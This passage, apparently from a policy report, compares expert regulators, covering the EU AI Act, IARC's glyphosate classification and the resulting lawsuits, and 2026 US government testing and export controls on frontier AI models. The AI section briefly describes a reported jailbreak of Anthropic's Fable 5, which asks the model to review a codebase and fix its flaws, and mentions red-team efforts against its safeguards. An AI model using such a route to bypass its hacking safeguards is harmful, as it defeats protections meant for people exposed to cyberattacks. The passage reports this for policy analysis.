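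Lawyers may also dispute how far the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Huxiu points out in its commentary that many of the Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before then. On that reading, a developer might have no duty to report a model that escaped during an internal test. Drug law has no such gap, because a company needs permission before giving an untested drug to its first volunteer.

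The Commission also has few staff for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). EMA has about 900 staff, and thousands of experts in national agencies do much of its assessment work.

### Delay and responsibility

Separating the opinion from the decision makes it easier to see when politicians depart from scientific advice. EFSA publishes its opinion before governments vote on a crop, so a minister who opposes the crop cannot easily pretend that EFSA found it dangerous. When FDA officials overruled their statisticians on aducanumab, the public had to learn about the disagreement from internal memos.

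In 2002, an EU court rejected Pfizer's challenge to a ban on one of its antibiotics in animal feed, which the EU had imposed against the advice of a scientific committee. The judges said the EU could do this because experts have no democratic mandate and cannot take political responsibility. But they also said that officials who reject an expert opinion must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

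The Commission's separate decision adds time even when nobody objects. If an assessment lasts a year, the Commission's 67 days are about 15% of the total wait. EFPIA, the drug industry's federation, has looked for ways to shorten this stage for cancer drugs. Lecanemab's delay was longer, and the committee kept its scientific opinion after reviewing new safety reports, though nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

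Decisions on genetically modified crops show how the EU can approve a product without anyone being clearly responsible. EFSA answers only for the science, governments abstain, and the Commission says the law obliged it to decide. A voter who objects to modified soya therefore has no obvious person to vote out. In 2017 the Commission proposed to publish each country's vote in the Appeal Committee and to ignore abstentions when counting the majority, which would have made it harder for governments to avoid taking a position.

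The AI Act avoids this problem, because the Commission is clearly responsible for any order to restrict a model. But the panel does not have to write an opinion on each release, so if the Commission does nothing about a dangerous model, there may be no expert opinion that it has to justify not following. The Commission also wants Europe to have a stronger AI industry and is helping to pay for large computing centres, so it both promotes and regulates the industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

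## Cancer-hazard classification and the glyphosate dispute

EFSA writes its opinions for officials who must then make a decision, while the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, publishes its findings for anyone who wants them. IARC cannot ban a chemical or require a warning, and it does not advise governments on whether they should. In 2015 it classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Within four years California had listed the chemical as a carcinogen because of that finding, and juries had ordered its maker to pay damages to cancer patients.

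### How IARC classifies a hazard

IARC recruits a new working group of scientists for each volume of its *Monographs*. According to the preamble to the series (IARC, 2019), members must declare their interests, and the agency publishes their names about two months before they meet. They then spend about eight days agreeing on a text and a classification. An expert with a conflict of interest may attend as an "invited specialist", who can join the discussion but cannot write about the cancer data or help choose the classification.

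The group assesses studies of people, studies of animals, and evidence on mechanisms, such as whether the agent damages DNA. Human evidence is "sufficient" if the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding occurs if, for example, farmers who sprayed one weedkiller also used another chemical that caused their cancers. If a causal link is credible but the group cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding, the evidence is "limited". Animal evidence usually counts as sufficient if the agent caused malignant tumours in two species or in two independent studies.

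| Group | Meaning | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence on mechanisms |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence too weak for the other groups |

For Group 2A, at least one of the two findings must involve people or human cells.

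The groups rank the strength of the evidence that an agent causes cancer, not the size of the risk. By 2019 IARC had put 120 agents in Group 1, according to The Cancer Atlas (2019). They include tobacco smoking and processed meat. Eating 50 grams of processed meat a day, about one hot dog, raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. In 2015 the World Health Organization cited an estimate attributing about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

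IARC's terms "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. The agency identifies hazards even when the risk appears low, partly because many populations' exposure to the agent is unknown. The title of its monograph series encouraged confusion between hazard and risk until 2019, when IARC changed "carcinogenic risks" to "carcinogenic hazards".

### Five findings on glyphosate

Monsanto had sold glyphosate as Roundup since 1974. In March 2015, seventeen experts met in Lyon to review it and four other pesticides. They found limited evidence in people that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. They also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it can damage DNA, so they put it in Group 2A.

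Other official bodies soon disagreed.

| Body | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | March 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| EFSA | November 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans |
| Joint UN panel on pesticide residues | May 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people through their diet |
| European Chemicals Agency | March 2017 | Evidence does not justify classifying it as a carcinogen |
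| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | December 2017 | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |

EFSA, the European Chemicals Agency and EPA considered much the same question as IARC and reached a different conclusion. EFSA's conclusion concerned a "hazard", the European Chemicals Agency classifies hazards without considering exposure, and EPA also judged whether glyphosate could cause cancer. The common explanation that IARC judged the hazard and everyone else judged the risk therefore doesn't fit these three agencies. It does fit the joint UN panel, which considered only residues in food. A farm worker who mixes and sprays the concentrate takes in far more glyphosate than someone who eats the residues, so the panel and IARC could both be right.

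### Which studies counted

IARC uses only published papers and reports that the public can obtain. Regulators also receive full reports of studies that manufacturers commissioned, and in 2015 most of these reports on glyphosate were confidential.

The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the DNA-damage tests that IARC and EPA listed. Almost all (99%) of the industry-commissioned tests that EPA relied on found no damage, while about 70% (83 of 118) of the published tests that IARC relied on found damage. Benbrook has been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, but other researchers can check his count against the two agencies' tables.

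Neither collection was a neutral sample, because manufacturers have an interest in negative results and journals are often more willing to publish positive ones. The tests also covered different substances. Many published tests used commercial weedkiller, which contains detergents that help glyphosate get into leaves, while EPA concentrated on glyphosate alone.

### Tumours in mice

The experts also interpreted some of the same animal data differently. In a 1983 study, male mice ate glyphosate for two years. A later re-examination of the kidneys found these tumours:

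| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 49 |
| 157 | 0 of 49 |
| 814 | 1 of 50 |
| 4,841 | 3 of 50 |

IARC's working group used a trend test, which measures whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would produce an upward trend at least this strong about 3% of the time, so the trend is statistically significant. For the same five tumours, EFSA gave more weight to comparing each treated group with the untreated one. Chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the top-dose and untreated mice about 32% of the time, so that difference is not statistically significant.

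Regulators had further reasons for doubt. They had more than a dozen rodent studies, each covering many organs and both sexes. If researchers make 200 comparisons at the 5% significance level and the chemical does nothing, about ten will look significant by chance. The top dose was also very high, equivalent to a 70-kilogram person eating about 340 grams of glyphosate a day.

IARC's defenders reply that kidney tumours are rare in mice, and that researchers use high doses because a group of 50 animals cannot reveal a small risk. In 2016 EPA's outside advisers disagreed about whether the agency had interpreted the animal studies correctly. The assessors had to make choices about method that could not be settled from the data, as the Red Book had warned about estimates of cancer risk.

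### What happened to farmers

The largest single study of people is the Agricultural Health Study, which the US National Cancer Institute helps run. In 2018, Andreotti and colleagues reported on 54,251 licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina, about 83% of whom had used glyphosate. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues combined that study with five others and focused on the most heavily exposed people. Also in 2019, Leon and colleagues pooled data on more than 316,000 farmers and farm workers in the United States, France and Norway.

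| Study | Comparison | Relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Andreotti and colleagues | Heaviest users and non-users | 0.87 (0.64–1.20) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Highest exposure in each study and the comparison group | 1.41 (1.13–1.75) |
| Leon and colleagues | Users and non-users | 0.95 (0.77–1.18) |

A relative risk of 1 means that exposed and unexposed people have the same risk. About 2% of Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma in their lifetime. If heavy exposure to glyphosate raised that risk by 41%, it would be about 2.8%, or eight more cases per 1,000 heavily exposed people.

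The five other studies in the meta-analysis compared people who already had lymphoma with people who did not, and asked both groups about their past pesticide use. Patients looking for the cause of their illness may remember more spraying than healthy people do, which would make glyphosate look more dangerous than it is. The Agricultural Health Study avoided this problem by questioning farmers before they fell ill. But more than a third of them did not answer the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later use, and errors in those estimates can hide a real effect.

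Zhang and colleagues also had to choose a result from the Agricultural Health Study, and they used the relative risk of 1.12 for exposure at least 20 years earlier because cancers take time to develop. Using the study's main figure, 0.87, would have lowered their combined estimate. Leon and colleagues found no overall increase, but they found a relative risk of 1.36 for the most common type of the disease, with a range that starts at 1.00. Together, the studies make a large increase in risk unlikely for most users but do not rule out a modest one among the heaviest users.

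### Accusations of bias

Each side accused the other's experts of conflicts of interest. Christopher Portier, a former US government scientist, had chaired the committee that recommended reviewing glyphosate. He attended the IARC meeting as an invited specialist, so under IARC's rules he had no part in choosing the classification. Soon after the meeting he agreed to advise lawyers suing Monsanto, and by 2017 they had paid him about $160,000.

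Aaron Blair, who chaired the working group, knew that newer data from the Agricultural Health Study showed no link between glyphosate and lymphoma. IARC's rules excluded the data because the researchers had not yet published them. Blair later testified that the data would have lowered his group's estimate of the risk. The rule prevents IARC from basing a classification on secret evidence, but in this case it also excluded some of the most relevant evidence.

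The lawsuits made internal Monsanto emails public. In one from 2015, an employee suggested that the company could write a paper for outside scientists to edit and sign, and recalled that it had handled a review published in 2000 that way. The review, by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans, and regulators and other researchers had often cited it. Monsanto denied ghostwriting it. *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted the review in late 2025. The journal's editor said that Monsanto employees appeared to have contributed without acknowledgement, and that the conclusions on cancer relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies.

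In another email, a Monsanto employee reported that an EPA official had offered to help stop a separate federal review of glyphosate. The chairman of the joint UN panel held an unpaid post at an institute that had received money from Monsanto.

These facts are good reasons to check both sides' work, but they do not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. Portier's fees cannot have changed the number of tumours in a 1983 experiment. Regulators had the underlying animal studies, so they could assess them without the retracted review. Manufacturers paid for most of those studies, as they do for drug trials, so it matters that outsiders can examine the data. An EU court ruled in 2019 that EFSA was wrong to withhold cancer studies of glyphosate, and a later EU law requires EFSA to publish most of the studies companies submit.

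### Proposition 65

In 1986 California's voters passed Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list. The law also requires the list to include any substance that IARC has identified as causing cancer in people or animals. State officials therefore added glyphosate in July 2017, without determining for themselves that it causes cancer.

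Monsanto argued in court that California had handed its lawmaking power to IARC, a foreign body that voters could not remove. A state appeals court rejected this argument in 2018, reasoning that the voters had made the basic policy decision themselves when they chose to rely on IARC.

The state did assess the risk after listing the chemical. Businesses do not have to warn people about exposures below a "no significant risk level", which officials set for glyphosate at 1,100 micrograms a day. The officials estimated that a lifetime of exposure at that level would cause no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people.

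Monsanto and a group of farm organisations then challenged the warnings under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make businesses state things they dispute. A federal judge blocked the requirement in February 2018, before it took effect, and blocked it permanently in 2020. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 2023, though glyphosate remained on California's list. Two of the three judges held that the state could not force companies to give a warning that most regulators' findings contradicted.

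A body with no power of its own becomes an arbiter when a law or court attaches a consequence to its finding. Senator Ferguson had noticed this about the Bureau of Standards and the Post Office, but the Post Office could still decide that the Bureau's evidence was insufficient, and it did. Under Proposition 65, California's officials could not reject a finding for that reason.

The working group's judgement about the animal studies therefore had a legal effect that the group had no reason to consider. If the group had called the animal evidence limited, the rules at the time would normally have put glyphosate in Group 2B, and California's automatic listing would not have applied. Such legal triggers also give companies a reason to attack the classifying body. In 2017 and 2018, Republican leaders of the House science committee questioned IARC's integrity and suggested that the United States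 might stop funding it.

### The lawsuits and *Monsanto v. Durnell*

IARC's finding had no automatic effect on private lawsuits, but it gave lawyers a respected source to cite, and thousands of people with lymphoma sued Monsanto, which Bayer bought in June 2018. In August 2018 a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which judges cut to about $20 million. In 2019 another jury awarded a couple more than $2 billion, later reduced to $87 million. Bayer announced settlements worth up to $10.9 billion in 2020, and it won many later trials.

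John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He won $1.25 million from Monsanto in Missouri because the product's label did not warn about cancer. Monsanto appealed, and on 25 June 2026 seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for the company in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*.

Federal law requires EPA to approve a pesticide's label and bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning and Monsanto had to use that label, so a state could not penalize the company for using it. The justices did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

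Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied that Congress had made registration only initial evidence that a label complies with the law. She cited a Roundup product that could leak. EPA approved its label without a leak warning in 1999 and later penalised Monsanto for the omission. She also argued that lawsuits push companies to look for dangers the agency has missed. Kavanaugh answered that anyone with new evidence can petition EPA and challenge its response in court.

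The ruling gives EPA's finding the kind of legal force that Proposition 65 gave IARC's, but in the opposite direction. EPA is better suited to this role, because Congress asked it to judge the evidence and approve the label. But in 2022 the Ninth Circuit threw out the health section of EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer. EPA had not replaced that decision when the Supreme Court ruled.

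*EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that states cannot change pesticide labels but can still regulate pesticides more strictly than EPA does. A state could even ban Roundup. People can also sue over matters other than the label, although *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bayer recently won a trial on claims of defective design, fraud and negligence.

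The ruling also weakened the position of patients in a settlement awaiting approval. A Missouri judge approved the settlement on 20 November 2026, and Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are. Some patients' lawyers thought this was too little, but others thought their clients might otherwise get nothing after the Supreme Court's decision. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer, and the settlement does not establish that it does.

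### Renewal in Europe and a new review in America

IARC's classification had no automatic consequence under EU law, but it strengthened a political campaign against glyphosate, and more than a million Europeans signed a petition for a ban. In July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern, though it listed some gaps in the data. Member countries deadlocked twice, so the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval until December 2033.

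EPA expects to finish its updated glyphosate assessment early in 2027 (Neeley 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). In August 2026 it invited public comments on its search of the scientific literature (Aidala 2026, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*). In September it agreed to share research with the Department of Health and Human Services, but EPA will still make the decision (Martin 2026, *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate*).

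In November, scientists at the National Institutes of Health, part of the health department, released new reviews of the evidence. According to Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), one review found an association between glyphosate weedkillers and blood cancers in people, and another found that glyphosate caused several types of tumour in laboratory animals. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) contrasts these findings with EPA's position but notes that they have not yet been peer-reviewed. Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) objects that the reviews contain no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link.

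EPA says it will evaluate the reviews as it would any other study. If the agency concludes that Roundup needs a cancer warning, it can require one, and Monsanto will then have to print it under the same federal law that protected the company in *Durnell*.

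## Government testing of frontier AI in the United States and Britain

Outsiders could argue about glyphosate because IARC and the regulators published their reasoning, including the number of mice with tumours. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also published evaluations until June 2026, when White House officials reportedly told it to stop. Later that month the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. The government published no standard for either decision.

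### CAISI's place in government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department laboratory that tested AD-X2. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 the Trump administration gave it its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that it tests models for abilities such as hacking and helping to build biological or nuclear weapons.

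CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The FDA spends about that much on drug review every two days. CAISI has also lost staff and struggled to keep a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over and left after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since then.

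No law requires a developer to let CAISI test a model before release, so the centre relies on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to evaluations before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI systems that agencies may buy. That agreement could give CAISI's findings some practical force, because agencies can decline to buy a model.

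### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test it.

Its staff ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. One consists of 285 difficult hacking exercises. Another, PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The table shows six of the nine results, with three American models for comparison.

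| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software, private test (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Software, public test | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning, mostly private test | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Advanced science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
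| Combined score, all nine benchmarks | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1,260 ± 28 |

DeepSeek came close to the best American models in science and mathematics but fell well behind in hacking, abstract reasoning and the private software test. The 32% hacking score is CAISI's estimate from a subset of the exercises, not a simple count of successes.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability *a*, each task has a difficulty *d*, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

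1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(a − d)</sup>)

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above DeepSeek, so its odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek leads GPT-5.4 mini by only 51 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that lead is about 54 points, so the tests do not establish which model is better.

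CAISI's main conclusion was that DeepSeek lagged behind the frontier "by about 8 months". To reach that figure, CAISI chose to weight the five fields equally, so its one test of abstract reasoning counted three times as much as each of its three mathematics tests. It then compared DeepSeek's combined score with those of American models and found that DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

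CAISI had good reasons to prefer its own figure. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, included two tests it considered free of leaked questions, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But eight months is an average over five fields, and someone worried about cyberattacks would care mostly about the hacking score. CAISI also limited how much text a model could process on each software and hacking task, to keep the comparison fair, and an attacker with more money could set a higher limit.

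The centre did not compare DeepSeek with a threshold for dangerous capabilities or recommend that anyone restrict it. Its report on earlier DeepSeek models, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, went further and concluded that their security flaws and censorship might pose risks to national security, but the centre could still only publish its opinion.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

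The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. ABC News reports that CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year. UK AISI typically tests major models before their release and also does research on AI safety. It cannot block a release, and it depends on developers for early access.

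In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies launched three models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5, reportedly without giving the institute access. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, but the models it most needs to test come from companies that the American government can pressure.

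### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic decided, without needing any public body's agreement, that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model only to a limited group of companies and organisations, so that they could look for security flaws.

President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for using them. They had to consult NIST's director but did not have to give CAISI a role.

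According to the White House's text of the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The partners are meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and early access would give them time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use a similar model. A developer takes on no legal duty just because its model is covered.

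Under the order, the NSA director sets the threshold. The order does not separately specify who decides whether a particular model has crossed it, but the director is the obvious candidate. Senator Ted Budd read the passage differently, writing in a letter to the White House that the agencies would set the threshold and the NSA director would decide when to share the results (Budd, 2026).

Trump also disclaimed any mandatory licence for new models. David Sacks, who had been Trump's main AI adviser, said the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime and dismissed fears of an "FDA for AI", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. Sacks overstated what the order does. It creates no licensing power, but a later section expressly preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted the order as a sign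 that the administration had little desire to regulate AI. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration used one of those existing powers against Anthropic.

Before that, on 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross to let CAISI publish as much as possible, partly because its reports had warned American businesses about flaws in Chinese models.

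One reason to keep the tests themselves secret is that developers can train a model on questions they have seen. But CAISI had already published scores from PortBench while keeping its questions private.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block hacking. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart.

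American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily tell American users from foreign ones, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

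Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the controls were necessary. He cited laws that let the government restrict civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The fullest early account of the reasons came from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

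Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but Lutnick's letter contained no rival account for outsiders to compare with Anthropic's.

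Axios later reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Amazon had warned the administration about jailbreaks, and that officials believed Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon had contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe what CAISI had found.

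Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but a letter telling one company that it needs a licence does not require their formal approval. Lutnick could therefore impose the requirement with fewer checks than Anthropic would have faced if it applied for a licence.

Anthropic's main objection was that no developer could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak was enough to force a recall, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. Lutnick's letter left unclear whether safeguards had to be impossible to get around or only had to stop an attacker from using most of Mythos's hacking ability. Fable failed the first standard, as did every other model, but one narrow jailbreak was weak evidence that it failed the second.

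The two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He said Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach people who should not have it, and had found the safeguards appropriate. Fable 5 stayed offline because Lutnick had not lifted the restrictions on it.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also added cybersecurity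 safeguards during the talks. These precautions are sensible, but none of them shows that Fable failed a test on 12 June and passed it on 30 June.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. By then, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

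OpenAI had already assessed GPT-5.6 under its own safety policy. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) concludes that Sol did not cross OpenAI's "Critical" line for hacking. It acknowledges that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gives this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

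On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

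CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model to everyone two days later. Altman said OpenAI had made changes during the talks but did not say what they were.

A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

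### The August framework and control of CAISI

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the beginning of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a set of cybersecurity assessments, so the framework does not cover other dangers such as help with biological weapons. Officials presented it to a few companies on 4 August and told them the government would not publish it. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

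The White House was meanwhile taking a more direct role in running CAISI. In about April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to both men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

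Supporters of the change think it could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Independent testers were never secure in the Commerce Department, as Allen Astin discovered at the Bureau of Standards. But outside scientists could examine the Bureau's battery data before defending his staff, and they cannot defend or correct a CAISI evaluation they have never seen.

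Cairncross's office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross was one of the officials who stopped CAISI from publishing. If he now also supervises CAISI's senior staff, he will influence the evidence, the judgement based on it and the action that follows.

| Event in 2026 | Setting the line | Producing the evidence | Judging the evidence | Acting on the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, April | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic limits access |
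| Export controls, June | Commerce, with no published standard | A reported jailbreak; government assessments, according to Commerce | Commerce | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic shuts off both models |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI under its own policy; officials, with no published standard | OpenAI and CAISI | OpenAI, then officials at Commerce and the White House | OpenAI limits the release and later widens it |
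| Voluntary framework, August | The NSA director, in secret | Government testers, if the developer gives access | Probably the NSA director | The developer, at least officially |

### Whether this is licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier AI in practice. It argues from the order of events. In June the government showed that it could take a company's best models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a limited launch and waited for approval. Officials then wrote a secret framework and called it voluntary, but every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president holding this power without rules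 or supervision by Congress.

Commentators with very different politics agree with much of this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the system a "de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described it as "informal" licensing without consistent rules.

The administration's denial is best supported in OpenAI's case. Nobody has produced an order requiring the company to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. No law requires a developer to wait for CAISI or the NSA before releasing a model.

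In Anthropic's case the denial does not fit the facts. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the company in writing to apply for a licence. Officially this was an export licence, and Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. In practice, the company had to withdraw its models until Lutnick changed his mind.

Kessler's testimony connects the two cases because it comes close to an official statement that developers who skip the voluntary process could face export controls. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

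The government therefore has a power that works like licensing. It used that power openly against one company, and its request to OpenAI two weeks later carried an obvious threat. The evidence that every developer now needs permission is weaker. Both cases happened within a month, before the framework existed, and no public report since then has described officials refusing a release. The American official who explained the restrictions on UK AISI said the government reviews every new frontier model, but that does not show that every release needs its approval. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell what would happen if a developer released a model after a bad result.

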